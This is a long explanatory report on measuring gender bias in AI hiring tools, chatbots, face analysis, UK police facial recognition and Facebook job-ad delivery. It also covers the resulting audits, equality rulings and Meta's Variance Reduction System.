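OpenAI found no difference in the overall quality of answers. Harmful stereotypes linked to a name occurred in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in around 1% for an older model on its worst tasks. The rates were highest for open-ended requests such as writing a story. As in the PNAS study, a low overall rate can hide a higher rate in one part of the data. If 5% of requests are for stories and 2% of those stories contain a stereotype, the overall rate is 0.1% even if no other answers contain one.

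A judge that reads answers in pairs is also poorly suited to detecting small numerical gaps. Recommending a salary of $4,921 a month to one user and $5,000 to another does not look like stereotyping, and only an average over many pairs would show that women regularly get the lower figure. This matters for first-person fairness because people ask chatbots for advice about their own salaries. *Study finds AI gives men and women different salary negotiation advice* (Broderick, 2026) reports on research in which the advice depended on the user's gender.

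The study was limited to English and to names associated with women or men. Users also give other cues to their gender, such as mentioning a husband or a pregnancy. OpenAI had an advantage over any outside group because it could draw on its users' real requests. An outside tester can swap names in invented requests but cannot know how common each kind of request is.

### The bias scores that laboratories publish

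Model builders also publish standard test results in the model cards or system cards for new releases. One widely used test is the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of questions about short scenes. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to German. In one scene, a man and a woman have both missed a lot of work, and the question is whose job is suffering because of family obligations. Nothing in the scene gives the answer, so the correct reply is "unknown". Another version of each scene adds the missing information.

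The bias score for ambiguous scenes is the product of two quantities. The first is twice the share of stereotyped answers among all answers that name a person, minus 1, so it runs from −1 to 1. The second is the model's error rate, or 1 minus its accuracy.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct answers ("unknown") | 930 | 350 |
| Answers that name a person | 70 | 650 |
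| Of these, stereotyped | 56 (80%) | 390 (60%) |
| Rescaled share | 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 | 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 |
| Bias score | 0.07 × 0.6 = 0.042 | 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13 |

Models A and B are both invented. Model A has the lower bias score because it seldom names anyone, but when it does, it follows the stereotype more often than Model B. A low score is a good sign for a service that can reply "unknown", but it is less informative about one that has to produce a number or a ranking, such as a résumé screener.

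The accuracies in the table are realistic. In Gnadt and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini answered 93% of the ambiguous questions correctly and Claude 3 Haiku 35%. All eight models preferred stereotyped answers to anti-stereotyped ones when the scene was ambiguous, and relied on stereotypes less when the scene contained the answer. When the scoring program could not interpret a reply, it counted the reply as "unknown", which made one model look more accurate on ambiguous questions than it was.

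Anthropic published English BBQ results for Claude 3 Haiku in its 2024 model card. Gnadt and colleagues measured a substantially higher bias score for the same model in German. Part of the difference may come from changes to the questions. The researchers dropped 27 of the original templates, about half of them because gendered wording was hard to avoid in German, and added six. Even so, a German employer could not have relied on the English figure. The models tested are also several generations old, and a buyer needs results for the version it will use.

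### What an employer or council can test

Before buying a hiring product, an employer can ask the seller which model it contains and request gender-swap results for the occupations and languages the employer recruits in. The PNAS study shows that a single average is not enough. The seller should also state whether the test used names or explicit labels, how many times it ran each application, and whether it tested the finished product or only the underlying model.

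The employer can then run its own test on past applications, if data-protection rules allow it. It should first submit the same application several times. If the scores vary widely, as they did on the platforms that Privacy International tested, the product has a problem that affects everyone, and small gender gaps will be hard to detect. The employer should then test the swapped pairs, separately for each occupation, and measure both the average gap in scores and how often the swap changes a decision. Suppose that, out of 200 pairs, only the man's version passes in 14 and only the woman's in four. The net disadvantage to women is ten in 200, or five percentage points. If the swap were equally likely to favour either gender, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

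The test should cover every step that people will rely on. A product that summarises an application, scores the summary and suggests a salary can add a little bias at each step. To test a care tool, a council can swap the gender in a sample of case notes, have the tool summarise both versions, and ask social workers to judge the level of need from each summary without telling them about the swap. That would address the question Rickman's study left open. The council or its supplier could adapt the code Rickman published for the original test.

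Testing has to continue after the purchase, because a supplier can replace the model inside a product without changing the product's name. The employer can rerun a fixed set of swapped pairs after each update. It should also monitor real selection rates by gender and occupation, and look more closely where it finds a gap, since swapping names cannot reveal proxies for gender in applicants' own wording.

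In the PNAS study, telling the models to ignore gender, the obvious remedy when tests reveal a gap, had almost no effect. Telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, both in occupations where women had been at a disadvantage and in those where they had not. Carrasco Farré says that, in his experience, many companies rely on such instructions.

Removing names and pronouns from an application before giving it to the model is more promising. In a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, Rozado (2026) recommends this masking but says that employers must still monitor the results for each group. A program recovered gender from masked résumés with 81% accuracy, which supports the need for monitoring. An employer can also switch to another model, have people score the applications, or set salaries from fixed pay bands instead of asking a model for a figure.

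None of these measures changes the associations inside the model, which employers usually cannot retrain. Employers also have no influence over the chatbots that applicants use to write their résumés. Councils have a similar problem, even when a tool uses a model with public weights, such as Gemma. The supplier could fine-tune that model on summaries that describe women's and men's needs in the same way, but a council that buys the finished tool has to persuade the supplier to do so.

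## Face analysis: what published audits changed

Buyers who cannot retrain a supplier's model can still hope that public criticism will make the supplier do it. The best-known test of whether this works comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose service is called Face++. All three label a photographed face "female" or "male" based on appearance, and do not identify the person.

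### A benchmark of politicians

Existing collections of faces for testing included few darker-skinned women. Lighter-skinned people made up 86.2% of Adience and 79.6% of the US government's IJB-A, and darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, all countries with many women in parliament. They labelled each person's gender using names, titles and the portrait. A dermatologist decided the skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers treated the three lightest steps as "lighter" and the rest as "darker".

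The table gives the percentage of faces that each service got wrong in 2017.

| | Share of benchmark | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

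Microsoft could have advertised an accuracy of almost 94%. Its overall error was 6.3%, the average of the four groups' error rates weighted by group size (0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0). Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the people in the benchmark but accounted for 70% of the mistakes. If the benchmark had had the same mix of people as IJB-A, the same four error rates would have produced an overall error of only 2.2%.

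Splitting the results by one characteristic at a time reveals some of the disparity but understates the error for people in both groups. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, roughly half the rate for darker-skinned women. Researchers call an analysis of such combined groups intersectional.

The African and European portraits differed in quality, which could have explained some of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone and still found the gap. But they had no access to the companies' training data, so they could not establish what had caused the errors.

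### The second test

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reran the benchmark in August 2018. It added Amazon and the smaller US company Kairos, neither of which the first audit had named.

| | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Overall error, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
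| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Their overall error rates fell by about six to eight percentage points, and their error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 points. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos had error rates similar to those of the named companies a year earlier.

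The improvements followed the audit and were largest in the group it had singled out, which suggests that publicity helped, but the evidence does not establish this. Without 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, nobody can say whether they improved more slowly than the other companies or started from a worse position. The researchers also sent the named companies their results before publication, so the effect of public embarrassment cannot be separated from the effect of learning the results. And because the second test used the same portraits as the first, a company could have improved more on parliamentary portraits than on other photographs.

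The re-audit shows that a large gap could shrink within months once a company worked on it. It also suggests that publicity had little effect on companies the first audit had not tested. Amazon and Kairos could have read that audit in February 2018 and tested their own products, yet six months later their products still made many errors on darker-skinned women.

The companies disputed parts of the method. IBM responded to the first audit with its own test on a similar set of parliamentary portraits, and reported that the new version of its service misclassified about 3.5% of darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini later measured an error rate of 17.0% for this group. A buyer who had only IBM's figure would have expected a much more accurate service.

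Amazon's objections went further. Matt Wood, an executive at its cloud-computing division, argued in January 2019 that the researchers had tested gender classification, whereas police use facial recognition, which identifies people by comparing faces. He also said they had used an outdated version and ignored the 99% confidence threshold that Amazon recommended for police work. Amazon's tests of a newer version had found no false matches at that threshold.

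Buolamwini replied that a company with one biased face product should check its others, and that Amazon's tests meant little unless it disclosed what kinds of people were in the photographs. Wood was right that an error rate for gender labels can't be used to estimate precisely how often a system falsely identifies people. But the 99% threshold was a setting for matching faces, so it did not address the errors in gender labels, and a later update did not change the product customers had in August 2018. Amazon suspended police use of its service in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so the audits were at most one of the reasons.

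### The UK police database

Wood's point about thresholds proved important in Britain. Police forces there can compare a photograph of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera, with about 19 million pictures taken of people in custody. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month. The software, from the German company Cognitec, gives each custody picture a similarity score and can leave out those below a threshold. A trained operator and then an investigating officer check the pictures it returns.

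Outsiders could buy access to the gender classifiers, and they have tested Facebook's job advertising by placing advertisements, but they cannot search a police database. The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, commissioned a test itself. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, describes how it took photographs of 401 volunteers (extras and police cadets) and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody pictures, split roughly evenly by sex and between Asian, Black and white people.

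In 3,914 of the searches, the volunteer's own picture was not in the database, so any match was wrong. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that returned at least one picture above the threshold.

| False positive rate at a threshold of | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 0.4% | 3.8% | 18.7% | 41.7% |
| All men | 0.1% | 1.5% | 7.3% | 23.2% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
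| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At 0.90 there were no false positives, and so no disparity. But the software found the right person in 91.9% of the searches where that person was in the database, compared with 99.0% at 0.80 and 99.8% at 0.70.

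As the threshold falls from 0.85 to 0.70, the gap between women and men widens from 0.3 to 18.5 percentage points. But the ratio of Black women's rate to white women's falls from 99 at 0.80 to about five at 0.70, even though far more searches for Black women went wrong at 0.70. The ratio of 99 is also fragile, because white women's 0.1% rate at 0.80 corresponds to roughly one false match in 800 searches, and one more would have halved it.

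The difference between women and men at 0.80 was statistically significant, but it came almost entirely from Black women. Without the Black volunteers, the false positive rate was about 1.2% for women and 1.9% for men, calculated from the laboratory's rates and the number of volunteers in each group. Figures for women as a whole would have hidden which women were affected, as they would have in *Gender Shades*.

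A false match puts somebody in the database at risk of police investigation, usually a person of the same sex and ethnicity as the suspect. How often this happens to each group also depends on whom the police are looking for. The laboratory recalculated its results assuming that suspects have the same mix of sexes and ethnicities as the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, white men then made up 29% of the top-ranked false matches and Black women 9%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of suspects can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias. That is true of the totals, but Black women were only about 1% of the people arrested in the figures it used, so their share of false matches was still about nine times their share of arrests.

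These rates come from clear photographs and a database about a hundredth the size of the real one, so they are not estimates of what happens in police work. The test examined only the finished software, not the faces Cognitec used to train it.

### Who knew, and what they did

Problems with women's faces were known before 2025. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that Home Office tests in 2022, a year after an upgrade, found more false positives for women than for men. According to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026), the department received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024, ministers learned of the bias that October, the final report arrived in April 2025, and the department published an updated version that December.

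Police chiefs learned of the findings in September 2024, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. According to the same documents, this significantly reduced the bias by race, age and gender. It also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

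The fall from 56% to 14% does not measure how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removed only about 8% of the correct matches. Either many of the lost matches were wrong, or pictures from real investigations score much lower than clear portraits, or both. A police force could find out by checking a sample of the lost matches against case outcomes.

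The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office says the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. Based on the laboratory's results, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the disparities appear.

The department believes the two human checks protect people from false matches, and the police reissued the training and guidance for them. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match, and the laboratory did not test how well officers catch the software's mistakes.

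Regulators could not have pressed the police to keep the higher threshold, because they did not know about the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, heard of it about a week before responding. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, since the office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said that forces had started using the technology without adequate safeguards.

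Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says that the police version of Cognitec's software dated from 2020 and that the company had since released better ones. The deployer had therefore not installed a remedy that the model builder had available, and it had tried and abandoned a second remedy, adjusting the threshold.

### Developments in 2026

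In January, Jones told Parliament that the government had asked the police inspectorate to check whether the bias had affected anyone, as part of an inspection due to begin by the end of March. In August the ICO published audits of five forces' use of facial recognition. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO made 107 recommendations, including some on checking accuracy and reducing bias, and that the forces accepted all of them at least in part.

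On 4 November the government announced plans for a law that would require independent testing of police technologies for bias by age, gender and race (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using a technology if the force broke the rules. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan but asked which safeguards Parliament would write into the law itself, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise.

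A replacement algorithm, from the French company Idemia, will be available to forces from 2027, although Wilding and Boffey reported in December 2025 that the Home Office expected it to be in operation in 2026. The department now describes it as "without bias", but the earlier Home Office *Summary* (2025) of the test results stated only that, at some settings, performance does not differ significantly between groups. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) examined differences in false positives at thresholds below 3,052, on that algorithm's own scale, and differences in correct matches above 3,981. Another police algorithm, from the Japanese company NEC, also showed an imbalance only at lower thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. The Home Office plans to recommend settings for the new service and monitor the results, but says the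 police can consider changing the settings nationally "as a matter of operational policy".

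## Job advertisements on Facebook: outside testing and two equality rulings

Facebook is easier to test from outside than police software because anyone can buy an advertisement there and get a report on how many women and men saw it. Journalists, campaigners and researchers have used these reports to test how Facebook distributes job advertisements, without access to its data or its model. In 2025, after complaints based on such tests, equality bodies in the Netherlands and France ruled that Facebook's owner, Meta, was discriminating by sex.

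### How Facebook decides who sees an ad

An advertiser supplies the ad, sets a budget, describes an audience and chooses an objective, such as reaching as many people as possible or getting as many clicks as possible. Facebook then decides which members of that audience see the ad, a step called ad delivery. Each time it has a space to fill, it runs an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that user. The ad with the highest total value wins. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula:

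total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a given user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an employer bids $10 and its ad has a quality score of 0.05. The model predicts a 1.1% chance of a click from a man and 0.9% from a woman, so the ad is worth 0.16 in his auction and 0.14 in hers. If the best competing ad is worth 0.15 in both, he sees the vacancy and she doesn't. These numbers are invented, and competing ads vary too much for real results to be so absolute, but the example shows how a small difference in predicted clicks can become a large difference in who sees a job.

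The model learns these predictions from users' past behaviour, so a group that rarely sees a certain kind of vacancy produces little evidence of interest in it. David Brody, a lawyer at a US civil rights organisation, argued in The Markup's *Does Facebook Still Sell Discriminatory Ads* (2020) that an algorithm can treat the circumstances of older Black women, which result from discrimination, as if they were preferences, and then apply those supposed preferences to the next similar user.

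Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers who showed in 2019 that Facebook's ad delivery was skewed by gender and race, noticed that the gender split of an ad's audience hardly changed while the ad ran. If Facebook were learning mainly from reactions to that ad, the split should have shifted as the clicks came in. In *Automated discrimination*, he told AlgorithmWatch that Facebook probably predicts clicks from how users reacted to similar ads in the past.

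Factors other than predicted clicks can also skew an ad's audience. *Algorithmic Bias* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2018) analysed a field test of an ad for science and technology careers that was meant to be gender-neutral. Fewer women than men saw it. Younger women are a prized audience and cost more to reach, so an algorithm optimised for the cheapest views showed the ad to more men. More men than women may also be online while an ad is running. A test of the delivery algorithm has to rule out such explanations.

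### Ads with no gender selected

The earliest criticism concerned how advertisers chose their audiences. ProPublica journalists showed that Facebook's targeting options let employers exclude people by race, age or gender. In a 2019 settlement with US civil rights groups, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting job, housing and credit ads by age, gender or postcode. According to the law firm Gupta Wessler, it also agreed to study bias in its own delivery algorithm, but did not commit to doing anything about it.

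AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, tested how Facebook delivers job ads by advertising real vacancies for six occupations in Germany, Poland, France, Spain and Switzerland. It targeted the ads only by location, which Facebook requires. In Germany, Facebook showed the ad for truck drivers to 4,864 men and 386 women (93% men), and an ad for child-care workers to 6,456 women and 258 men (96% women). The two ads ran at the same time, so neither the number of men online nor the higher price of reaching women can explain both results.

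The ads were not entirely neutral, because they used the masculine form of each job title and a picture related to the job. In a second experiment in France, AlgorithmWatch varied the wording and picture of an ad for truck-driving jobs. One version used only the feminine job title, another showed a country road instead of a truck, and another showed cosmetics. The gender split of the audience depended mostly on the picture. An employer can therefore influence who sees a vacancy without selecting a gender. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023) found that advertisers ran many campaigns whose pictures showed people of only one apparent gender.

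AlgorithmWatch also bought ads on Google, where the differences were smaller and followed no consistent pattern. In Germany, the ad Google showed most to women was the one for truck drivers. But Google required a fixed limit on the price of each click and Facebook did not, so the results do not show which company's algorithm is more biased.

Global Witness, an international campaign group, also advertised real vacancies. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, said the ads used gender-neutral pictures and wording (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Anadolu Agency, 2026). In its tests in France and the Netherlands, Global Witness limited the audience only to adults who lived in the country or had recently been there, and chose an objective that directed the ads to people likely to click (*New evidence of Facebook's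 sexist algorithm*, Global Witness, 2023).

In the UK in 2021, Global Witness found that 96% of the people who saw its ad for mechanics were men and 95% of those who saw its ad for nursery nurses were women. Men made up 75% of the audience for its pilot ad, and women made up 77% of the audience for its psychologist ad. The group later ran tests in the Netherlands, France, Ireland, India and South Africa. In one set of results, women were 97% of the audience for receptionist ads and men were 96% of the audience for mechanic ads, according to *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, by the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira.

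*Facebook faces new allegations of gender discrimination in its delivery of job ads* (Duffy and Dotto, 2023), a CNN report, gives two exceptions to this pattern. Women made up only 39% of the Indian audience for psychologist jobs, and as much as 45% of the South African audience for pilot jobs. A seventh test, in Indonesia, failed because Facebook could not identify the gender of many people who saw the ads.

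Such percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many women could have seen the ad. If women were 30% of the Indian users online during the test, they would have been overrepresented in a 39% female audience. Comparing ads that ran in the same country at the same time is more informative than looking at any single percentage.

### Testing jobs that need the same qualifications

Facebook could still argue that more men than women are qualified to drive a truck. US employment law allows advertisers to prefer people who have the qualifications a job requires, so showing an ad to a skewed audience is not necessarily discriminatory. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) presents a test designed to address this objection.

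The researchers bought ads in pairs, for jobs that require similar qualifications at companies that employ different proportions of women and men. For example, 98% of delivery drivers for the pizza chain Domino's were men, while more than half of drivers for the grocery service Instacart were women. The researchers ran both ads at the same time and targeted the same people, roughly equal numbers of women and men from North Carolina's voter records. If Facebook showed the Instacart ad to a larger share of women, neither qualifications nor competition from other advertisers would explain the difference.

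The researchers ran each pair of ads three times on each platform with the conversion objective, which favours people likely to respond. They then repeated the Facebook tests with the reach objective, which is meant to maximise the audience. The last three columns give the number of runs with a statistically significant gender difference between the two ads.

| Job | Companies compared, with women's share of the relevant workforce | Facebook, conversion | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, conversion |
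|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2%), Instacart (over 50%) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (14–19%), Netflix (35%) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18% in car dealerships), Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

In all nine Facebook tests with the conversion objective, where the advertiser asks for likely applicants, the ad for the employer or industry with more women reached a larger share of women. The differences were smaller but did not disappear with the reach objective, where the advertiser asks for the largest possible audience. Imana and colleagues therefore attribute them to the platform. If the differences had appeared only with the conversion objective, Facebook could have said it was following the advertiser's instructions.

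LinkedIn does not report the gender of an ad's audience, so the researchers inferred it. They divided North Carolina's counties in half, then targeted only men in one half and only women in the other. They could then tell each viewer's gender from the viewer's county. LinkedIn withheld the county when very few people there had seen the ad, which left out 31% to 44% of the views in one set of runs.

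These gaps in the data make the LinkedIn result less conclusive. In one run, the researchers could count 241 views by men and 233 by women for the Domino's ad, and 194 by men and 232 by women for the Instacart ad. Women's share was 49.2% for Domino's and 54.5% for Instacart, a difference of 5.3 percentage points. With *p* as women's share of all 900 views (0.517), the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/474 + 1/426)), or about 3.3 points. The difference is 1.6 standard errors, below the significance threshold of 1.96, but a real difference of five points could easily have gone undetected. On Facebook, the differences for the sales jobs were at least 11 standard errors.

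MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) described the Facebook result as sex discrimination under US law. Imana and colleagues wrote only that Facebook's algorithms may be responsible for unlawful outcomes, because it is unclear whether the relevant employment law covers advertising platforms.

### What the audience figures leave out

These tests could show that Facebook's system sent equally open vacancies to different audiences, but not why. The model might have used the gender on a user's profile, a proxy such as the pages a user follows, or an association between pictures and past clicks. AlgorithmWatch came closest to identifying the mechanism by varying the pictures, which showed what the system responded to but not what it had learned from.

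Outsiders also could not tell whether the predictions were accurate. Perhaps women would have clicked on the truck-driver ad less often than men, or Facebook underestimated their interest. Meta could find out by showing some job ads to a random sample of users and comparing the clicks with its predictions. An advertiser cannot do this, because Facebook chooses who sees the ad even when the advertiser asks only to reach as many people as possible.

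The audience figures also cover only the people who were shown the ad, not who applied for the job, who would have applied after seeing it, or who was hired. A woman who doesn't see a job ad cannot know that Facebook showed it to someone else, so AlgorithmWatch thought victims might find discrimination impossible to prove.

Some evidence about real employers' ads, rather than test ads, comes from a complaint that Real Women in Trucking, a US group, filed in December 2022 with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination. The group had searched Meta's public archive of ads. Insurance Journal's *Facebook Accused by Female Truckers of Skewing Job Ads* (2022) reports that the complaint listed about 80 ads with skewed audiences. One, for truck drivers in North Carolina, reached an audience that was 5% female, although women made up 54% of the Facebook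 users interested in job hunting. Because the group picked ads that were skewed, the list does not show how common the problem is. The employers' choice of pictures may also have contributed to the skew.

Testers also depend on the platform's cooperation. Facebook suspended all of AlgorithmWatch's ads in Spain, calling them a "get rich quick scheme", and Google suspended the group's account a few days after the group sent questions. Money is a smaller obstacle. Imana and colleagues spent nearly $5,000 on ads, though their study also took several months of work.

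### From test results to complaints

In 2021, Global Witness used its UK results to complain to the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality body, and to the Information Commissioner's Office. Facebook had also approved job ads from Global Witness that deliberately excluded women or people over 55, which Global Witness withdrew before anyone saw them. Both complaints were still under investigation in June 2023, according to Duffy and Dotto.

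That month Global Witness, Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French women's rights organisation Fondation des Femmes filed four more complaints, with the equality body and the data-protection authority in both France and the Netherlands. Femmes Ingénieures, an association of women engineers, was also a complainant in the French equality case. Two organisations brought the Dutch case, so no jobseeker had to prove that she had missed a particular vacancy.

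### The Dutch ruling

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta Platforms Ireland, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated on grounds of gender. The claimants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, summarise the Institute's reasoning.

The institute first had to decide whether Meta was responsible, since employers write the ads and do the hiring. It held that showing vacancies to users is a service under Dutch equal-treatment law, which prohibits companies from discriminating when they provide a service. Meta was therefore responsible for how it showed the ads, whatever the employers had done.

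Global Witness had not shown how the algorithm worked, but the institute found its results strong enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination. This shifted the burden of proof to Meta, which failed to rebut the presumption. The missing information about the algorithm therefore counted against Meta, which had it, rather than the groups that could not get it.

According to the ruling, as quoted in Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, Meta also "acknowledged that the gender data point can be part of the algorithm", which no outside test had established. Meta did not refute that this information could promote stereotyping. Bannor told Anadolu Agency that Meta had said at the hearing that the algorithm used age, interests, location and gender, among other data.

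Finally, the institute held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm stereotypes users and to take measures to neutralise this. Meta had not shown that it did either. On this reasoning, a platform cannot defend itself by saying it never measured the problem. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* connects the duty to the algorithm's learning from clicks, which can reinforce stereotypes unintentionally if nobody monitors it.

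Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of their sex. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Showing ads to the people most likely to click is neutral on its face, so the discrimination could be called indirect even though gender could be one of the system's inputs. A claim of indirect discrimination also suited the evidence, because the claimants had measured the system's effects but could not prove which data had produced them.

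The claimants had also alleged age discrimination because some ads reached certain age groups more than others, but the institute found no age discrimination.

The ruling is not legally binding, but experts told Dotto that a court would have to consider the institute's findings if the case went further. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer who specialises in AI, said the ruling could lead to fines from the data-protection authority or orders to change the algorithm.

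### The French ruling

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent authority that handles discrimination complaints, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that the system for distributing job ads "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and that this was indirect discrimination, according to the trade magazine HRD (*Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*). Like the Dutch institute, it held Meta responsible for the distribution system, which operates after an employer has placed an ad.

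The decision was a recommendation. It asked Meta Ireland and Facebook France to make sure job ads are non-discriminatory and gave them three months to report the measures they had taken, Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). HRD describes the three months as a deadline for putting the measures in place, which overstates what the French body asked for in that time.

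Eight months earlier, the Dutch institute had already found that Facebook's algorithm discriminated by gender, although the complainants said this decision appeared to be the first such finding by a European regulator about a social media platform. The two decisions support each other because separate bodies applying different national laws came to the same view of the same system.

### Meta's reply

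Meta said of the French decision, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options." In the Dutch case it argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it, and it declined to comment to CNN. In earlier statements the company said that it does not allow employers to target job ads by gender. Meta told Duffy and Dotto that by 2023 this rule applied in France and the Netherlands, as well as in the US, Canada and dozens of other places in Europe.

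The rule does not fix the problem in the complaint, because Global Witness had selected no gender and each ad still reached mostly one gender. The rule may even make the skew harder for an employer to correct. If Facebook's report shows that only 5% of the people who saw a vacancy were women, the employer cannot direct a second ad at women. It can still change the picture or choose the reach objective, which reduced the difference in Imana and colleagues' tests.

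Facebook told Global Witness in 2021 that its system tries to show people ads that will interest them. This is reasonable for shoes or holidays, but with job ads, a prediction based on what other women clicked can keep a vacancy from a woman who wants the job. Bannor similarly argues that a user's profile does not show whether that person is suitable or qualified.

### The correction Meta built in the United States

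Meta already had a system for correcting skewed ad delivery. The US Department of Justice had sued the company over its delivery of housing ads, and in a 2022 settlement Meta agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. The settlement covers only housing ads in the United States, but Meta chose to apply the system to US job and credit ads too.

The system compares the people who see an ad with those who could have seen it. It calculates women's and men's shares of all the ad views that the eligible audience received in the previous 30 days, then their shares of the views of this ad. The variance is half the sum of the two differences:

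variance = ½ × (|women's eligible share − women's actual share| + |men's eligible share − men's actual share|)

Women made up 7% of the audience for AlgorithmWatch's truck-driver ad. If they had accounted for half of the eligible views, the gender variance would be ½ × (0.43 + 0.43), or 43%. The settlement requires a gender variance of no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views.

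When the variance is too high, the system changes the bids. In the invented auction above, raising the bid for the woman from $10 to $12 would increase the ad's value from 0.14 to 0.158, enough to beat the competing ad at 0.15. The part of the system that adjusts bids does not receive individual users' gender. But *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if this part achieves its goal, the effect is the same as if it did receive that information.

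Imana, Shen and colleagues carried out the first independent test of the correction in 2025, running the same ads with and without it in 36 pairs. The correction worked well for race, reducing the variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 comparisons. The evidence on gender is weaker because there was little to correct. In 15 of the 18 gender comparisons, the variance was below 5% even without the correction.

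On average, the corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people and cost the advertiser 12% more per person reached. In four of six comparisons for one ad, the gap narrowed while fewer people in both groups saw the ad. The researchers also tested an alternative that splits an ad's budget. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost. Fairer delivery therefore doesn't require the extra expense, which comes from Meta's design.

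The settlement's measure also has a loophole, because it counts views instead of people. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the views are evenly split and the measure shows no disparity. An outside reviewer checks Meta's compliance every four months, but Meta pays the reviewer and supplies the totals, and the reviewer does not run test ads.

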